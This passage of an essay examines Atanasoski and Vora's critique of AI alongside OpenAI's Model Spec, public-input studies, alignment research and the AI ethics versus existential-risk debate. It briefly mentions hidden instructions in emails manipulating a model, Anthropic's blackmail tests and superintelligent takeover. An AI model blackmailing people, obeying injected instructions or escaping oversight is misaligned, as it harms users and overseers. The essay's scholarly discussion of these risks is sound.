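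"Intent" means more than the literal instruction. The model should consider what the user would want if they knew about a consequence they had overlooked. For example, it might point out that they could regret sending an angry email, but it should leave the decision to them. According to a passage of the Spec quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency.

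The model should consider people other than OpenAI, developers and users through harm minimization and care, which includes attending to their circumstances. If a landlord uses GPT to screen tenants, the model should take the tenants' circumstances into account, but it follows the landlord's instructions.

This chain of command needn't be a ranking of human beings. A car goes where its driver steers it, whatever a pedestrian would like, and we don't conclude that its makers think less of pedestrians. Limiting who can command the model also makes it more secure. If everyone affected could command it, so could a swindler who hides instructions in an email, and the new Spec lists manipulation by third parties among its main sources of risk. The chain of command doesn't sort people by race or gender. Atanasoski would ask who usually gets to be the landlord, which depends far more on housing and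 wealth than on anything OpenAI writes.

OpenAI has in one way become more careful about speaking for humanity. It explained in March that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want models to pursue this goal autonomously, because OpenAI would then have to adjudicate morality "at a very broad level". Mowshowitz regrets that the October revision also cut back a section called "Love humanity", which OpenAI had treated as a matter of style. A reader of Atanasoski might regret the cut less, because a chain of command at least shows who is in charge, which an appeal to love of humanity does not.

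### Asking the public

OpenAI does not claim that it should choose a model's values alone. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

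Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and another model did the same in parallel. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some for the next version of the Spec, deferred others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It considered, for instance, whether more permissive rules could enable mass manipulation. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it said it was less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of the chain of command. The public could therefore influence the defaults more easily than the firm limits. The 80% figure also measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, on prompts that OpenAI chose.

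A larger study could fix some of this, for example by dropping the requirement that participants read English. That would better answer whose values a system follows, but it would do little to answer who counts. Some participants lived in Kenya and, like Sama's staff before them, read and judged unpleasant or contentious text. But OpenAI had consulted the participants as members of the public and hired Sama's staff as labour. A participant's disagreement with OpenAI's rules could become a proposed amendment, while a labeller who was unsure about the rules sent a query that may never have been answered.

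Researchers have also tried to measure whose values models reflect. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg, Baker and colleagues (2024) compared how five OpenAI models and people in 107 countries and territories answered questions from international values surveys. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking the later models to answer as a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's in 71 to 81% of cases. The newest model tested, GPT-4o, is now several generations old, so the results may not hold for current models. National averages also hide disagreements within a country, including any between employers and employees.

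### Replies from alignment research

Many alignment researchers would say they never needed universal human values. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. A system can meet this definition for a Kenyan labeller or an American landlord without anyone deciding what humanity values. The definition answers the complaint that alignment researchers mistake the liberal subject for everyone. It doesn't answer the facial recognition argument, which is about what happens when a system works as its operator wishes. It also covers less of current practice than it once did, because OpenAI now wants its models to apply human values in situations their instructions don't address.

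Another reply is to keep systems correctable. Under a section of the new Spec, GPT should support people's attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down. If people can correct a model later, its developers don't have to get the values right the first time, and a group that they overlooked could still have its objection met. But at present the correction has to come from OpenAI or, within its limits, developers and users, so the overlooked group has to persuade one of them.

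In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that the task in aligning AI is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, without first establishing which morality is true. He does not think that following a user's intentions is enough, since users may intend to harm others. He considers three ways to find such principles: looking for values that cultures already share, such as human rights; combining people's views democratically; and using John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will hold in society.

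Gabriel's proposal mainly addresses whose values to follow, but the veil of ignorance also has implications for who counts. Someone who might turn out to be a labeller would want limits on exposure, proper counselling and an answer when they asked about an ambiguous story. They might still accept a wage that is low by American standards if the alternative was no job.

Atanasoski could object that the chooser behind the veil is again the liberal subject, a person without a history. The philosopher Charles Mills made a related charge in *The Racial Contract* (1997), that the social contract had in practice been an agreement among white people to treat others as less than full persons. Mills later altered Rawls's device so that the choosers know they may be entering a society with a history of racial domination and have to decide what that society owes the victims. If that works, the liberal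 tradition can repair at least part of the fault that Atanasoski and Vora find in it. Gabriel's approach allows the same change.

### Could a developer use the critique?

Atanasoski told Weiss that if a technology encourages relations "that we're not happy with", people should ask how to redirect it or change the way they use it. But "we" may include a landlord and a tenant who are unhappy with quite different things, so her standard needs some way to settle disagreements between them, which is what Gabriel is looking for.

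ChatGPT's detector protected users from harmful text by exposing labellers to it. Looking at relations shows both effects, but it doesn't tell a developer whether to build such a detector.

Workers have made more definite demands. In an interview that the AI Now Institute published in early 2026, Joan Kinyua, the founding president of the Data Labelers Association, asked for normal hours, fair pay and medical cover. A developer could write all of these into a contract with an outsourcing firm, and the case for them doesn't depend on a theory of technoliberalism. Kinyua also wants to know whom she is working for and what she is helping to build, and to discuss the work with them, because she "might have better feedback". She mentioned a colleague at Tech for Animals, which explains to him what its AI is for and includes him in decisions. This demand is closer to Atanasoski's concerns because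 it would change labellers' standing as well as their pay. A company could start to meet it by answering labellers who ask what counts as sexual violence.

Atanasoski's remark about profit concerns a problem that developers cannot solve. An engineer at OpenAI may be able to get a contractor's staff better pay, but has no power over whether profit remains the industry's main value. Atanasoski told Weiss that she saw openings for policy as well as design, but did not describe the policies. Chad Wilson, who reviewed *Surrogate Humanity* for the *Journal of American Culture*, noticed a similar gap in the book. Each chapter ends with glimpses of technology that resists the problems Atanasoski and Vora describe, and Wilson thought this resistance "needs further exploration".

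## The dispute between AI ethics and existential-risk perspectives

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked AI companies to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

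The letter calling for an AI pause cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four objected to the letter. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying, "Ignoring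 active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton told CNN that year that Gebru's concerns were different from his own and not "existentially serious", as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) recounts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

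The two sides had more in common than these remarks suggest. The Future of Life Institute also asked for independent audits, legal liability for harm and institutions to cope with economic disruption. The Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the harms people already feel. In their reply, Gebru and her colleagues dismissed "powerful digital minds" as imaginary, which is hard to maintain after AI's mathematical proofs and Anthropic's blackmail tests. But their point about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the systems are.

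### Atanasoski and the critics of AGI

Atanasoski does not seem to have taken part in the exchange. Her published views are closer to Gebru's side, since she also cares about who does the work behind AI and whom the products harm. But she thinks fixing bias is not enough, and she and Vora are skeptical of the "humanity" that people on the other side speak for.

Atanasoski's critique could be extended to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, though she has not made these points herself. The institute asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?", which seems to imply that losing the other jobs would matter less. It also wanted AI systems to be "loyal", a quality employers used to look for in servants. The first point is a little unfair, because the letter also asks for measures to deal with economic disruption.

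In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a related critique of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. They trace the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century and argue that AGI's supporters use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They group the ideas behind AGI under the acronym TESCREAL, which covers seven movements from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything, since the beliefs are only loosely connected.

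Gebru and Torres accuse particular movements, so a critic can check who belonged to them and what they believed. Atanasoski and Vora's argument doesn't depend on who belonged to a movement, because someone who has never heard of longtermism can still imagine freedom as having somebody else do the cleaning. The two pairs would also disagree about remedies. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. But facial recognition is a defined task, and Atanasoski's worry about its use by the police would remain even if the software passed every test.

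### Help or destruction

Schnepf applies *Surrogate Humanity* most directly to arguments about AI's future. In a 2020 editorial, Dimock asked how people could create algorithms that would "help rather than destroy us", and suggested that literary scholars might join engineers in doing so. Schnepf calls the contrast between helping and destroying "a false opposition", because in the helpful future, less-than-human assistants would serve people who already count as fully human, and the old labour relations would continue.

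Schnepf also thinks this future flatters literary scholars. Atanasoski and Vora cite the journalist Kevin Drum, who predicted that robots would take people's jobs and leave them free "to read or write poetry". A literary scholar who accepts this prediction can see their own occupation as the purpose of human life.

Schnepf is right that a future with helpful machines could still be unjust. That doesn't make it much like a future in which AI destroys people, because a cleaner nobody respects is still alive and can organise. Schnepf examines only the helpful future, not whether AI could destroy people. Dimock's question is still reasonable, though it needs a further option, AI that neither kills people nor depends on a servant class.

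Atanasoski still refuses to sort technologies into good and bad in her more recent work. *Technocreep and the Politics of Things Not Seen* (Atanasoski and Parvin, 2025) collects essays and artworks on technologies that people find creepy, including border surveillance, sexcams and home assistants. According to its publisher, the book demonstrates that nobody can assess such technologies simply as harmful or useful, or as a matter of privacy against surveillance. One chapter concerns Alexa and disability, a subject that illustrates the difficulty. A voice assistant may let a disabled person run their own home while it also picks up the voices of visitors and care workers. Counting up benefits and harms would miss how the device changes what these people can ask of one another, and what Amazon learns about them all.

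This differs from Bender's current position. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call it an "untenable middle ground" to acknowledge the harms of AI while leaving room for responsible use. Atanasoski has helped set up AI degrees and hardly treats the technology as something to shun. She therefore doesn't fit the description in *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) of a movement that has largely refused to engage seriously with the subject. Kagan-Kans's complaint does have some force on the question of extinction.

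*Technocreep* opens with an "Interview with ChatGPT", but neither the publisher's description nor any chapter title mentions extinction or loss of control. The published descriptions of two recent events don't mention them either. AI Forensics' *Diagrammatics of AI* (2025) reproduces the description of a symposium in Bonn that took *Surrogate Humanity* as its starting point. The organisers listed tech oligarchies, "technofascist regimes", a new AI Cold War and grassroots organising around generative AI. Of these, the AI Cold War is closest to a safety concern, since the Future of Life Institute had also complained of an "out-of-control race" between AI labs.

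In April 2026 Atanasoski held an online dialogue with Jennifer Rhee, a literary scholar who has written on robots and dehumanised labour. The announcement, Ohio State's *Vital Intelligences* (2026), promised a feminist alternative to Silicon Valley's dreams of an AGI "that can stand in for friendship, care, and intimacy". It presents AGI as a bad substitute for other people and does not raise the possibility that AGI might kill people.

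Refusing to call a home assistant harmful or useful makes sense, because it affects many people in many ways. Extinction, by contrast, is a plainly harmful outcome. Atanasoski and Parvin's approach can help someone study the companies and armies that might cause it, but it gives no reason to be neutral about extinction itself.

### The distraction claim

Some critics would defend Atanasoski's neglect of extinction by arguing that talking about it distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into causal steps and finds several of them weak. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which crowd out concern for present harms. But the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and hype does not necessarily reduce concern. The paper does accept that technology executives who resist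 regulation while advocating self-regulation could distract from present harms.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that warnings about existential risk draw public attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes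 were, or how much they would matter.

The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two studies that used this measure. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them. All groups in the third study considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

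In the second study, however, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. It did not recur in the larger third study, so it may have been due to chance.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. However, they measured responses to a few items read once, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. Participants can also give high scores to every danger, while a foundation has to divide its money and a parliament has to divide its time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence about individuals that does not settle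 questions of funding, expertise and regulation.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of scholarly work in September 2024 and, after screening, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Almost none discussed the conditions the imagined systems would depend on, such as investment, chips, data centres and the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to these conditions and less to the worst possible outcome.

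Atanasoski and Vora would recognise the omission, since it resembles how Alfred and Mechanical Turk kept workers out of sight. But a gap in the literature on extinction doesn't show that this literature drew attention away from other issues. Bareis and colleagues argue that attention is limited, so giving it to one future takes it away from another issue. That would be true if the total amount of attention were fixed, but every kind of interest in AI grew enormously after 2022.

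Some of Bareis and colleagues' political examples are stronger than others. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and the state's governor rejected. It would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable, which is close to the accountability that Gebru and her colleagues had asked for. Less plausibly, they credit the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen is a leading opponent of slowing AI down, and Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

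The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes a more careful case about money and influence in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The group takes long-term risks seriously but rejects an exclusive focus on AGI. It points out that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that a fellowship the foundation funded placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

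Loi and colleagues' main argument is that longtermists multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of future lives it would prevent. If that number is practically infinite, even a 1% chance of catastrophe outweighs any harm to people living now, including harm from a labeller's working conditions. Loi and colleagues conclude that the longtermist framework "is designed to override the other".

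The arithmetic is a problem for anyone who relies on it, but people can also worry about extinction for the sake of those already alive, whose number is finite. The evidence on funding is incomplete. A sum given to safety shows that safety has rich supporters. To show that it displaced other work, one would need to know what the foundation would have funded otherwise, and whether support for work on labour and discrimination fell as a result.

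Loi and colleagues also suspect that a focus on long-term risks suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current business models. This fits the one-sentence statement, which company heads could sign without committing to anything, but it fits the pause letter badly, since six months without training new models would have cost those companies a great deal.

Atanasoski's critique doesn't depend on the distraction claim, because a person could worry equally about extinction and bias and still picture humanity as people much like themselves. Hoes and Gilardi's participants all lived in two rich countries, and the present harms they feared most included misinformation and job loss. Their answers are little evidence of whether they would worry about a data worker in Nairobi. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* comes closer to Atanasoski's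 question. It urges readers to ask "whose livelihood is at stake" in the fear of extinction, and argues that the usual focus on immediate harms doesn't capture the situation of the global South either.

Safety advocates also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, but that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health.

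### Attempts to join the two concerns

Existential-risk scholars have usually imagined catastrophe as a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. Kasirzadeh tries to join their concerns with those of AI ethics by adding an accumulative route, in which many smaller harms might weaken institutions until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes permanent collapse.

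In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, AI assistants feed people propaganda tailored to their prejudices, and hackers use household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve, because people who trust nothing they read can't agree on what to do about unemployment or surveillance. On this account, efforts to address manipulation or protect workers' rights also address existential risk.

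This thought experiment shows how a collapse could happen, but not that one is likely. Societies also adapt and recover, sometimes from much worse. Stronger institutions might not stop a very capable system with the wrong goals, so Kasirzadeh offers accumulation as an additional route to catastrophe.

Atanasoski could probably accept much of this. Kasirzadeh places AI within economies, governments and armies, and doesn't treat the harm that companies do now as minor compared with the risk from a future machine. But Atanasoski would probably object that Kasirzadeh concentrates on social harms that could destabilise the whole system, while much of the exploitation that Atanasoski and Vora describe keeps the system running. The Kenyan labellers, for example, made ChatGPT more dependable, and slavery lasted for centuries in societies that considered themselves stable. Kasirzadeh does not claim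 that harms matter only if they lead to collapse, but a government that ranked harms by their contribution to existential risk might put the harm to the labellers near the bottom.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) starts from institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as something like a separate species. Schnepf makes the same complaint on different grounds, objecting to how these visions portray the human rather than the machine.

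Kapoor and colleagues' new essay announces a research organisation and explains its outlook with a chart of how seriously people take two things: AI's power to transform society and the obstacles that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Other people, who take only the obstacles seriously, want to protect existing professions and rules from disruption. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how to make trials faster while keeping them safe. They regard alignment as one of several defences and think society's resilience is the most neglected.

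Atanasoski would probably welcome their view that technology doesn't transform society by itself, since she and Vora made the same objection to Rifkin. But she has no obvious place on the chart. She doesn't expect machines to remake the world, and she doesn't defend the existing order, which she believes rests on a ranking of human beings.

Atanasoski would probably also object to the word "bottleneck". Kapoor and colleagues count political pushback among the things that slow AI down. As an example of defending the status quo for its own sake, they cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. But a taxi driver who resists may accept the safety figures and need the income. Atanasoski and Vora treat the power to refuse work as part of what makes a worker different from a tool, so they would be reluctant to see refusal mainly as a delay. They would still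 need to address the deaths that safer cars would prevent.

Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions and plan to study the disruption of labour markets. Atanasoski might press them on who decides what counts as an improvement. In the medical example, that would mean asking who enrols in the faster trials and who can afford the resulting drugs.
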